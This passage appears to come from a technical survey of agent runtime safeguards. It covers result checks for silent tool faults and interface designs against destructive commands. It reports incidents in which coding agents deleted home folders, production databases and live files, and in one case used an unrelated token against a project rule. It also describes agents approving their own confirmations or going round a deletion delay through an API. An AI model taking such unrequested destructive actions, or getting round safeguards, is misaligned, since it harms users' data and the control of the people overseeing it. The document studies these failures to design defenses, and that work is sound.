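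PORTICO also relies on every call passing through it and on a catalog that correctly maps each call to its effects. The catalog is easy to write for a tool that reads one file, but harder for a shell, where a single command can read, delete and upload many files.

### Commands outside the language, and the cost of wrappers

TACIT has a similar limit. Agents often need other programs, and Scala's rules don't apply to programs that TACIT starts. The agent has to request specific commands from a permitted list, and Odersky and colleagues accept that the protection is then only as good as that list. They recommend listing only safe commands, such as `git diff` and the Scala build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

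The second example shows how hard it is to write such a list. `sbt` builds a project by running Scala code stored in the project's own files. An agent allowed to edit those files and run `sbt` could make the build delete something that the agent's own typed code could not.

Databases and web services raise the same difficulty. If a tool accepts whole queries as text, a type checker can't distinguish `DROP TABLE orders` from a harmless query. Adam and colleagues can limit which web domains a tool contacts, but reading a post and publishing one may use the same domain. For shell commands, their prototype makes all file changes temporary and checks them against the policy when the command ends. This works without analyzing the command in advance, but it still permits a wrong deletion in a folder where the policy allows deletions.

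Typed tools also take work to write. The shared part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and anyone who writes or changes it has to know the experimental tracking feature. Each set of tools also needs a typed wrapper. The wrappers for the airline and shop tasks were a few hundred lines each, about as long as the JSON schemas they replaced. An agent can draft the wrappers from existing schemas, but a person should check them.

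That check matters because the compiler accepts some declarations without verifying them. Scala's safe mode lets a library author mark a module with `@assumeSafe`, which exempts its code from the restrictions and makes the author responsible for its safety. If a supposedly pure function in that module writes a file, the compiler will accept agent code that calls it from places where file writes are forbidden. Like the hints, `@assumeSafe` is an unverified label, but a team can review a few of these marks in its own library far more easily than the hints on every server its agents might use.

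## Warning the model or withholding the result

Types and permissions limit what a tool can do, but they can't show whether the number it returns is right. When a runtime suspects that a result is wrong, it can pass the result on with a warning or keep it from the agent. How well either works depends on three things that people often run together:

- *Evidence* is a reason to think that this particular result is wrong, such as a second query that contradicts it.
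- *Permission* is an instruction that allows the agent to answer that it doesn't know.
- *Enforcement* means that the runtime, not the agent, decides what happens to a suspect result.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tests warning the model and withholding the result separately. Dip and colleagues audited research APIs and built SilentGuard, a set of runtime checks that need no extra language model calls.

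### Checking a count without knowing the answer

Most of the experiments use a catalog of 400 records. A typical task is to count the records that passed quality control and come from a tumor. The catalog returns only a number, so the agent can't read the records to check whether a filter worked.

SilentGuard sends extra queries and compares the counts. Every record that matches condition A either matches condition B or doesn't, so "A and B" plus "A and not B" must equal A. Suppose that 120 records match A and 45 of them also match B:

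| What the service does | "A and B" | "A and not B" | Sum | A alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 45 | 75 | 120 | 120 | Passes |
| Ignores the second condition | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | Fails |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Fails |
| Adds one to every count | 46 | 76 | 122 | 121 | Fails |

SilentGuard repeats this test for each condition in the request, at a cost of two extra queries per condition.

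The check misses some faults. If the service matches `batch_1` to anything that begins with those characters, it also counts `batch_10`. The filter "not `batch_1`" leaves out the same records, so the sum is still correct. The check can also fail on a service that is working as designed, because a record with a null may match neither "B" nor "not B", as in SQL.

Dip and colleagues call this an *exact check* because it holds for any service that applies its filters correctly, apart from complications such as nulls and live data. Another exact check changes a filter's value and tests whether the count also changes. A *learned check* is a pattern in earlier responses, such as prices always being above zero, and it may have held by luck. If a pattern held in all *n* earlier examples, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2). Ten examples give a rate of about 8%, and 98 give 1%.

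When a check fails, SilentGuard repeats the call once. If the check fails again, the next step depends on the estimate:

- **1% or less, which includes every exact check:** the runtime removes the value and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined. From then on it accepts only counts that have passed the check. If the agent submits two that have not, the runtime itself answers that the count cannot be determined.
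- **More than 1%:** the agent sees the value together with a warning.

No learned check in these experiments had enough examples to reach 1%, so SilentGuard only ever withheld a value because of an exact check.

### What each ingredient contributes

The main test used six faults that recur on every call, so repeating a call returns the same wrong number. The table shows how often agents gave a wrong count.

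| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models (average) | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

The warning hardly helped the open models, though they noticed it. After an earlier version of the warning, they still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of runs, but their stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 when nothing was wrong. Of the wrong answers, 40% mentioned the warning, which gives the user a chance to doubt the number. Users rarely get that chance without a warning from the runtime. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents that had adopted a corrupted result warned the user in 4.2% of answers.

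The agents may have persisted partly because the tasks asked for an answer in the form `count=<n>`, which leaves no obvious room for "I don't know". Giving them permission to say so reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. The prompt also told agents not to trust responses blindly and to check them against the request, so some of the improvement may come from that advice. Without evidence, the same prompt barely helped, and 73.3% of answers were wrong.

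A prompt that encourages caution can also backfire. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that false warnings planted in untrusted content can stop agents from taking legitimate actions, and that prompts that put caution first can make this worse.

To separate evidence from enforcement, Dip and colleagues had one language model judge each result in four set-ups. These are the open models' wrong answers:

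| What the judge saw | Agent got the verdict as advice | Runtime withheld what the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the response | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The extra counts as well | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Enforcement doesn't help without evidence, because a wrong count looks like any other number and the judge has no reason to reject it. Evidence alone also did little for these models. When given the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of faulty runs, but the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

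The frontier models differed more from one another. A warning was nearly enough for Sol, but not for Terra or Luna. It also lowered accuracy for all three on tasks without a fault, where their average was 92.1% with no guard, 71.8% with the warning and 98.1% with SilentGuard. The drop is odd, since the count check should not fail when the service works. These runs took place at Genentech, which doesn't release the logs, so outsiders can't look for the cause.

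The count check worked much better when the runtime ran it than when these models had to run it themselves. When the models ran it, they gave wrong answers in 4.5% of faulty runs, but they answered only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly.

### The price of withholding

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding the count. When a fault was present, the open models answered that the count could not be determined in 95.8% of runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Many of the lost correct answers probably come from one fault that breaks "not" queries. With that fault, the count is often right, but SilentGuard withholds it because the extra queries fail.

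This looks less severe in a more realistic mix, where a quarter of the calls are faulty. Agents with SilentGuard then answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of their answers are wrong. Agents without a guard answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of their answers are wrong.

The 1.7% figure applies to faults that the check was designed to catch. Dip and colleagues wrote six more faults after they finished the method, and ran them through the runtime without a model. SilentGuard reduced wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct counts also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining errors occurred where the check detected nothing. One of the undetected faults matched words by their stems, which keeps the sums consistent, as in the `batch_1` example.

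When the task was to list the matching records and the fault was new, the share of correct lists fell from 56.7% to 7.1% and the share of wrong ones from 37.8% to 11.5%. The runtime prevented about 26 wrong lists per hundred runs but also lost about 50 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong list does almost twice as much harm as a correct one does good, which may well be true for an audit or a medical question but probably isn't for a casual search.

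Dip and colleagues also tried *auto-repair*, in which the runtime recounts using a different method. On the original faults, this looked better than withholding, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. On the new faults, 49 of the 216 counts were wrong repairs that the runtime marked as verified. Users have even less reason to question these than an ordinary wrong answer.

Withholding a result does less harm when the agent has another way to get the answer. In the earlier test on real research APIs, rejecting an unknown filter name and listing the allowed ones let agents correct most of their requests. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, no such list was available. SilentGuard detected that changing the date didn't change the count, and wrong answers fell from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

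### When a warning does help

*Outcome Monitors* reports a much better result for warnings. Its method uses learned checks and never withholds anything. On difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, its warnings raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

These warnings also listed other tools that could do the same step. The benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the list, and completion rose by 11.4 percentage points when they restored it. A more detailed description of the fault made no measurable difference. ToolMaze has substitute tools, whereas the catalog kept returning the same wrong count. A warning therefore seems to help most when the agent has a better alternative to repeating the suspect number.

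The catalog experiment offers some support for this. When the warning also named recovery tools, 37.2% of the open models' answers were wrong, compared with 70.1% with the plain warning. But the agents rarely recovered the right count, and mostly switched to saying they didn't know.

Learned checks also miss many faults. On the catalog, the checks from *Outcome Monitors* fired in 3.5% of faulty runs. In the paper's own test, which used faults copied from real incidents, they caught 83% of the faults that showed up in structured values but only 22% of those inside plausible text.

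### Checking the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues check what the agent is about to tell the user instead of each tool result. Their Monitor combines ordinary code with a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once a visible error has occurred, the second model reviews each further step and can give the agent up to five instructions. The final answer then goes through these checks:

1. If the answer is a total, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent received.
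2. For other answers, the code looks for the main values in the tools' output and objects if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate it.
4. The second model checks whether the agent has answered the question that the user asked.

When a check fails, the agent receives an instruction to correct its answer and can resubmit once, so a false alarm does less harm than it would with a hard block. The code matters too, as the results of an earlier version suggest. That version only asked the second model whether an answer was made up, and of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

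The Monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%, whereas SilentGuard lowered correct answers on the catalog. Kaynar and colleagues' tasks had an alternative route, and the agent got another chance to find it. Some of the gain may have come from good advice, since the second model was stronger than any of the agents and the two Llama models improved most. With the Monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less but also gave fewer correct answers.

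On partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A shortened table causes no visible error, so the Monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs. Recalculating doesn't help either, because in the earlier sales example, the half of the rows the agent received does add up to $32,000. To catch the missing rows, the runtime would have to get the table's row count from the database, which is the kind of extra query SilentGuard sends.

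### Postconditions and model reviewers

A developer can also specify what a tool's result must look like. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) give each tool a *precondition*, which must hold before the call, and a *postcondition*, which its result must satisfy. A hotel search might require known travel dates before the call and at least one hotel with a price in the result. The runtime keeps its own record of trusted facts. If a result fails its postcondition, the runtime discards the result and leaves the record unchanged.

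With GPT-5.2, the system completed an average of 57.0% of tasks in three areas of MCP-Universe, a benchmark of real MCP tools. It completed 52.5% without preconditions and 46.2% without postconditions, so checking results mattered more than checking calls. The paper doesn't report how many rejections were justified. More than half of the rejections after a call were of empty results, some of which may have been correct.

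The Silent Error Review in IBM's *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of handwritten conditions. The model reads the user's request and the tool's response and judges whether the tool accomplished the task fully, partly or not at all. The review is meant to catch replies such as "Service under maintenance" that arrive with status 200. On a set of database questions, it nearly doubled one of the two success scores and reduced the number of steps the agent took.

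Both methods can catch a visibly wrong response, but they would miss the catalog's count of 120 because it is plausible. A reviewer that sees only the request and the response is in the same position as the judge without evidence, whose blocking left 70.8% of answers wrong.

### From reading data to changing it

The evidence for withholding comes mostly from tools that read data, and it applies only in part to operations that change data. A runtime can safely send extra count queries, but it can't test a deletion by deleting a slightly different set of records. Withholding also protects less, because it can stop a wrong count from spreading but can't reverse a payment that has already gone through. *ToolGate* can keep a failed booking out of its record of trusted facts, but the booking may still exist.

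The same problem affects checks at the end of a task. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had a model review finished customer-service conversations. It rejected 61% of the incorrect outcomes and 17% of the correct ones, but they point out that a rejection at that stage can leave refunds and cancellations in place. The reviewer also had little evidence, because it received at most the last eight messages and had no access to the database.

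Even a loud failure can mislead when an operation has side effects. A payment may go through before the connection breaks, leaving the agent with a timeout error. If the agent retries, the customer pays twice. On ToolMaze, sending every call twice worked better than SilentGuard when the fault affected only the first call, but it repeated 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

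*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a runtime that checks the current state after an unclear error and repeats the call only if the change has not already happened. The runtime also attaches an *idempotency key*, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request. In a simulation where agents had to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, the share of runs with duplicate effects fell from 72% to 20% at the highest fault level.

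The comparison overstates the method's advantage because the baseline agents were told to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. The remaining 20% is still a useful warning. Some services take a while to show a change, so a check right after the operation can miss it. Someone also has to write a specific check for each task.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement also helps with actions. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which tested agents that operate computer-aided design software, enforced verification almost eliminated silent failures. *Soteria* (2026) enforces rules such as reading every file back after writing it. Without enforcement, Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks, though a broken rule doesn't necessarily mean a wrong file. SilentGuard's list of exact checks also includes reading back a change, but Dip and colleagues did not test it.

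Reading back shows that a change took place, but not that it was the right one. In the earlier example, where the agent deleted the wrong year's sales figures, a check that the file is gone would pass.

A check that runs before an operation can prevent damage as well as report it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes read-only checks that block changes to airline bookings when those changes would break the airline's rules. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, as some silent violations became rejections that the agent could respond to. Such checks work for rules that software can evaluate from the current data, but they can't determine which booking the user meant.

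## Destructive commands whose target is unclear

An operation is *destructive* if it removes or overwrites something that nobody can easily restore. That depends partly on *reversibility*, which is whether another copy exists and how hard it is to put back. If someone deletes a program's compiled files, the next build recreates them in a minute or two. Deleting its source code can destroy years of work if there is no other copy. It also depends on *extent*, which is how much is lost, including anything that disappears along with the named item. A shop can re-enter one lost order from a confirmation email, but not 50,000.

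The same command can therefore be destructive on one computer and harmless on another, which a fixed label on a tool can't express.

An operation is *ambiguous* if the user's request and the known state of the system do not settle what it will affect. Three tests help to identify such operations:

| Test | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Does the name lead to exactly one thing? | A script deletes the folder in `$build_dir`, but the variable may be empty |
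| Extent | Does the caller know how much will disappear? | A query deletes all "old" orders, but nobody has counted them |
| State | Is the system in the state that the caller assumes? | A command resets the test database, but the connection leads to production |

*Production* is the live system that customers use. These commands are all unambiguous to the computer, which resolves each one to a target and runs it if the user has permission.

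Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a routine clean-up in which Claude ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are project folders, but `~/` is the user's home folder, so the command also deleted documents, family photos and stored passwords. The syntax was valid and the agent had permission to delete everything in the home folder, even though the clean-up was meant only for the project.

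In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex reports that the agent sent a deletion command through PowerShell to cmd, an older shell. The user thinks the folder's name got lost on the way, so that the command deleted the whole workspace instead of a small temporary folder.

### Links that led out of the folder

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a *mirror*, a second copy of a project on the same Windows computer. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

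The mirror contained 614 *junctions*, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there, leaving the junctions themselves in place. It logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The developer attributes the other 48,218, deleted in 103 seconds, to the live project.

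The target test would have passed, since the mirror was a single, correctly named folder, but the extent test would have failed, because the script deleted more than seven times as many files as the mirror held. This could happen without any command returning an error. The agent told the developer that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

The loss was much worse because the script also damaged the folder with the project's local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts file access, but Antipov notes that it does not work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. The figures come from the developer's since-deleted Reddit post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has confirmed them independently.

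### An exact target in the wrong environment

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reports that the agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in *staging*, a separate environment for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with login details and decided to solve it by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains, and used it to send this request:

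```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The request passes the target test because the ID belongs to exactly one volume, but it fails the state test because that volume held production data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, as in the Gemini CLI case, but the request contained nothing about the environment. The deletion also affected more than it appeared to, because the volume's backups disappeared from view along with it.

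Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the request was made. The API carried it out immediately, whereas the same deletion in Railway's dashboard would have taken effect after 48 hours. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the delay did not cover the API.

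Much of the fault lay in permissions, because the token gave access to the whole account. Crane wrote that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab lists several but admits that the token page did not make the choice obvious. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, either, and a project rule prohibited it from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Crane's newest usable backup was three months old, and the statement went out before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the newer data. Railway later restored all the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports.

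### A deletion list from the wrong file

Alexey Grigorev runs an online platform for data courses and manages its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a *state file* that lists the resources it manages. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how that file led to the loss of the platform in February 2026:

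1. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. With no record of existing resources, Terraform began to create everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but some duplicates already existed.
3. Claude Code began to delete the duplicates one by one. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop.
4. The agent unpacked that folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system.
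5. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, and the database, network and servers disappeared.

Terraform deleted the production system only because the missing file came back and gave it an accurate list of production resources. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, a report for Fortune, Nolan (2026) calls the set-up mistake on the new laptop the root cause, but that mistake accounts for the duplicates and not, by itself, for the deletion.

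This deletion fails all three tests. The command does not specify a target, so what it deletes depends on which state file is in the folder. Neither Grigorev nor the agent checked the number of resources, and the agent apparently assumed that the file listed only the duplicates. Terraform normally asks for confirmation before deleting anything, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step.

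Grigorev accepts the blame for relying too heavily on the agent and on untested backups. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had put the new website in the same Terraform set-up as the course platform, although Claude had advised keeping them separate. The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours.

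### A comparison that empties a database

In the July 2026 case, a developer had let Claude Opus 5 work directly on the production database of a personal website. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which does not sound like a destructive command. Prisma is a tool for managing databases, and `diff` compares two versions of a database's structure.

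Prisma needs a disposable *shadow database* for some comparisons. It empties this database, replays the project's recorded changes in it and examines the resulting structure. The agent supplied the production database's address as `--shadow-database-url`, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. It did not recreate two of them, even as empty tables, because the project's record of changes was out of date. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

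The address led to exactly one database, so the command would have passed the target test, but it would have failed the state test because the database was not disposable. Prisma treated it as disposable based only on the parameter's name. A simple check would refuse any shadow database that already contains tables with data.

People have made the same mistake. On Railway's forum, azarapersi describes losing every table through the same parameter in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, and *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (2026) reports another case from May. The agent's broad permissions made the July loss possible, but the interface made the mistake easy for humans too.

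A list of dangerous commands protects only against the commands it includes. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* had already introduced a check that detects popular coding agents and requires explicit confirmation before `migrate reset`. On 17 July 2026, Prisma (2026) extended the check to `db push --accept-data-loss`. The loss came eleven days later through `migrate diff`, which neither announcement mentions.

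### Cyera's count of 188 incidents

These four cases attracted attention partly because they were dramatic. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) draws on a broader set of 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the records, and researchers at the data-security company Cyera reviewed the results. The paper reports 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker. Deletion and destroyed code form the largest subgroup of damage, with 65 cases.

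The published categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total. They also include robotaxis that stopped in traffic and trading agents that lost money, so 188 is not a count of deletions. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, which Railway's account contradicts. Cyera also has a commercial interest, since *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (Cyera, 2026) promotes the company's product for guarding agents.

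The collection shows that agents from several companies have deleted things their users wanted to keep. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without damage. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, but agents also became much more popular around then. The collection also doesn't show how many of the 65 deletions would have failed one of the three tests.

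### Checks on files and folders

In all four losses, the agent could act on an assumption without stating it. A better interface makes the caller state the assumption, or shows what the operation will do before it starts. The designs below are established engineering practice, but the accounts of these losses don't measure how many accidents each design prevents.

The simplest is not to *overwrite by default*. If a name is already in use, the tool returns an error, and the caller has to choose another name or explicitly ask for a replacement. Python offers both behaviors:

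```python
open("report.csv", "w")   # empties the file if it exists
open("report.csv", "x")   # raises FileExistsError if it exists
```

The second form checks for the file and creates it in a single step, so another program cannot create a file with that name between the check and the creation. This rule would have prevented the chain of overwrites that Gupta suspected in the Gemini CLI loss. It might also have interrupted the Grigorev loss, where the agent replaced the current state file with the old one before it ran `terraform destroy`. The rule would not have helped in the other three losses, which involved only deletions.

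A tool that deletes folders should also *refuse to follow links out of the folder*. It isn't enough to check how a path begins:

```text
C:\mirror\data             a junction to C:\project\data
C:\mirror\data\prices.csv  really C:\project\data\prices.csv
```

The second path begins with `C:\mirror`, but the file belongs to the live project. A safer tool works like this:

1. It finds the real location of the folder that the caller wants to delete.
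2. It checks whether each item inside is a link, before opening it.
3. If the item is a link, the tool removes only the link or stops with an error.
4. If the item is an ordinary file or folder, the tool confirms that its real location is still inside the original folder.

In Python 3.8 and later, the standard function for deleting folders, `shutil.rmtree`, does not delete the contents of folders that Windows junctions point to. An agent that writes its own deletion loop loses that protection unless it also checks for junctions.

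### Expected rows and versions

A caller can also *state the expected number of rows*. The tool runs the deletion inside a transaction, counts the deleted rows and compares the count with the caller's number:

```sql
START TRANSACTION;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE source = 'demo';
-- The tool expected 212 rows but counted 1,480.
ROLLBACK;
```

The rollback restores all 1,480 rows. If the numbers match, the tool sends `COMMIT` instead. The same check works for files if the tool counts them before deleting any. In the mirror case, a count that ignored the junctions would have given 7,332 files, and the script could have stopped at the 7,333rd.

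The expected count has to come from a source independent of the deletion, such as the user's request or the log of the program that created the rows. If the agent gets it by running the same filter, the two counts will agree even when the filter is wrong. A count would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent expected to delete one volume and deleted one.

Prisma's latest version has a cruder form of this protection. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes row limits for queries, set to 10,000 in the example, and an optional rule that rejects any `DELETE` without a condition. Both are useful, but a condition such as `id > 0` satisfies the rule and may still match every row.

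A *version check before a write* tests whether something has changed since the caller last looked. Suppose an agent reads a product whose version number is 8 and then changes its price:

```sql
UPDATE products SET price = 450, version = 9
WHERE id = 17 AND version = 8;
```

If somebody else has edited the product in the meantime, its version is no longer 8, and the query changes nothing. The database reports this as a success with zero rows changed, so the tool has to raise an error when the count is zero.

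Prisma 8 applies the idea to whole databases. Each database has a marker with the version of its structure, and each planned change specifies the version it starts from. If these versions differ, Prisma refuses to run the change. Madden writes that this stops a change when the connection leads to the wrong database, but it does so only if that database's version differs from the intended one's. If staging and production have the same structure, their markers match, and the change can run on the wrong one.

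### Plans, environments and delays

Many tools offer a *dry run*, which lists what an operation would do without doing it. A dry run protects the user only if the real run does the same thing. With Terraform, this takes two commands:

```bash
terraform plan -destroy -out=cleanup.plan
terraform apply cleanup.plan
```

Terraform can split a deletion into two commands. The first saves the list of planned deletions without deleting anything. After somebody has read the list, the second carries out the saved plan. If Terraform's state has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan, and the user has to make a new one.

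Grigorev's first warning shows how useful such a list can be. Grigorev stopped the run because Terraform displayed far too many new resources. A list that included the production database might also have led Grigorev to stop before the deletion. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands personally.

An approval should therefore cover only the operations listed when it was given. Madden compares Prisma's old `--accept-data-loss` option to a blank cheque, because it permitted any data loss the command caused. In Prisma 8, the `-y` option of `db update` accepts only the operations in the current plan. An agent could still add `-y` without reading that plan, so a stricter tool would require the identifier of a plan that a person has approved. Crane similarly wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself.

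*Naming the environment* addresses the mistake in the PocketOS case. The caller states where it believes the target is, and the tool compares this with its own records:

```graphql
mutation {
  volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...", environment: "staging")
}
```

The Railway API request that deleted the database had no parameter for naming the intended environment. With one, the API could have reported that the volume belonged to production. The environment should be recorded with the volume or database itself, because a setting on the agent's side may itself be wrong. A token that works only in staging gives similar protection, even if the agent omits the environment name.

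*Delayed deletion* gives people time to notice a mistake before it becomes permanent. The tool hides the item or marks it for deletion, reports the date it will be deleted, and provides a way to restore it. The idea is older than coding agents. After a large outage in 2022, Atlassian promised to use delayed deletion for all customer data. After the PocketOS loss, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

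The delay helps only if people can find and restore the data in time. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway user reconnected a volume during the waiting period but still couldn't access its contents. The delay also protects only against the kind of deletion it applies to. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the user docrocket-mad lost data by running `DROP SCHEMA` inside a database. A delay on deleting volumes didn't help because the volume still existed.

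### One deletion from start to finish

Suppose a sales demonstration added 212 test orders to a shop's staging database, and the user asks an agent to remove them. The agent has to request a plan before it can delete anything:

```json
{
  "environment": "staging",
  "table": "orders",
  "where": "source = 'demo'",
  "expected_rows": 212
}
```

The number comes from the demonstration's log. In this invented example, several things go wrong:

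| Step | What the tool finds | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a plan | The connection leads to production | Error: "This is production, not staging" |
| The agent switches to staging and tries again | The filter also matches orders from earlier demonstrations | Error: "1,480 rows match, not 212" |
| The agent adds the date of the demonstration | The filter matches 212 orders | Plan 41, with a list of the orders |
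| The user approves plan 41 | A colleague has just edited one of the orders | Error: "Order 9031 has changed since plan 41" |
| The agent requests a new plan, and the user approves it | The environment, rows and versions all match | "212 orders hidden. Permanent deletion in 48 hours. To restore them, use plan 42" |

The first two errors require no decision from the user, because the agent has enough information to correct its request. Neither attempt changes any data. The third error requires a new decision, since the colleague may have had a reason to keep order 9031. Just before it hides the orders, the tool locks them and compares them with the approved list, so that nobody can change them between the check and the deletion.

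The user approves the plan in a window controlled by the runtime. If approval were a parameter, the agent could set it without asking the user, as happened with `confirm=true` in the tests by Yao and colleagues.

The interface can still delete the wrong orders. If the user gives the wrong date and another demonstration also created 212 orders, every automatic check will pass. The user might notice the mistake in the list of orders, or within the next 48 hours.

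None of this helps if the agent can bypass the tool. Railway's dashboard already had a delay, but the PocketOS agent avoided it by sending its request straight to the API, and Madden concedes that no tool can restrain a program that has the database credentials. In this example, the agent's own database account should therefore be able to read orders but not delete them, and only the deletion tool should have the password that allows both.

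## Whether runtimes should refuse ambiguous destructive operations

The checks in the last section belong to individual tools, and an agent that writes its own script goes without them. A broader proposal puts the check in the runtime, which carries out every call:

1. The agent requests a destructive operation.
2. The runtime applies the three tests of target, extent and state.
3. If the operation fails any of them, the runtime does not carry out the call. It returns an error that identifies the open point and what would settle it.

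The agent can retry the call with the missing fact, but it cannot bypass the test. The proposal is therefore stricter than a warning, which still lets the call run, but less strict than a ban on deletion.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) offers a formal definition of ambiguity that fits. Let *h* and *h′* be two possible histories of the outside world, Γ(*h*) what the agent can observe after *h*, and *A*(*h*) the next actions that are safe after *h*. The interface creates ambiguity when

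Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h′*) = ∅

In other words, the two situations look the same to the agent, but no action is safe in both. A volume ID, for example, looks the same whether the volume holds test data or customer data. Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because looking up the missing fact or asking the user is usually safe in both situations. It makes sense if it covers only actions that change something, which are the ones a refusal blocks.

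*Agents as Software* (2026) has a good example of what a refusal could contain. When an agent tries to refund $127 for an order, a monitor blocks the call because the return status must be "received" but is "not_shipped". Seeing both values, the agent can work out what has to happen before the refund.

### Rules that runtimes already apply

The narrowest rules concern edits to text. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, Claude Code replaces a passage only if it occurs exactly once in the file. Mistral Vibe does the same, and its tool for writing whole files can create a file but not overwrite one. Gemini CLI instead tries progressively looser matches, and if they all fail, a model repairs the edit.

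Some research systems use fixed code to check whole operations. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), when a user asks to delete record `rec-123`, the runtime lets the agent delete only that record. It first calculates the deletion's impact and ties the result to the exact request, so the call fails if the agent switches to `rec-124` or the data changes before the call runs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) accepts each user confirmation only once, and only for the exact arguments the user confirmed. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* mostly enforce airline policy, but one rejects changes to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

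Coding products mostly rely on a second model to review risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews risky calls and blocks those whose targets the agent guessed. In one case, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. Codex has a similar reviewer, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it examines only actions that need approval, such as those that would leave the sandbox.

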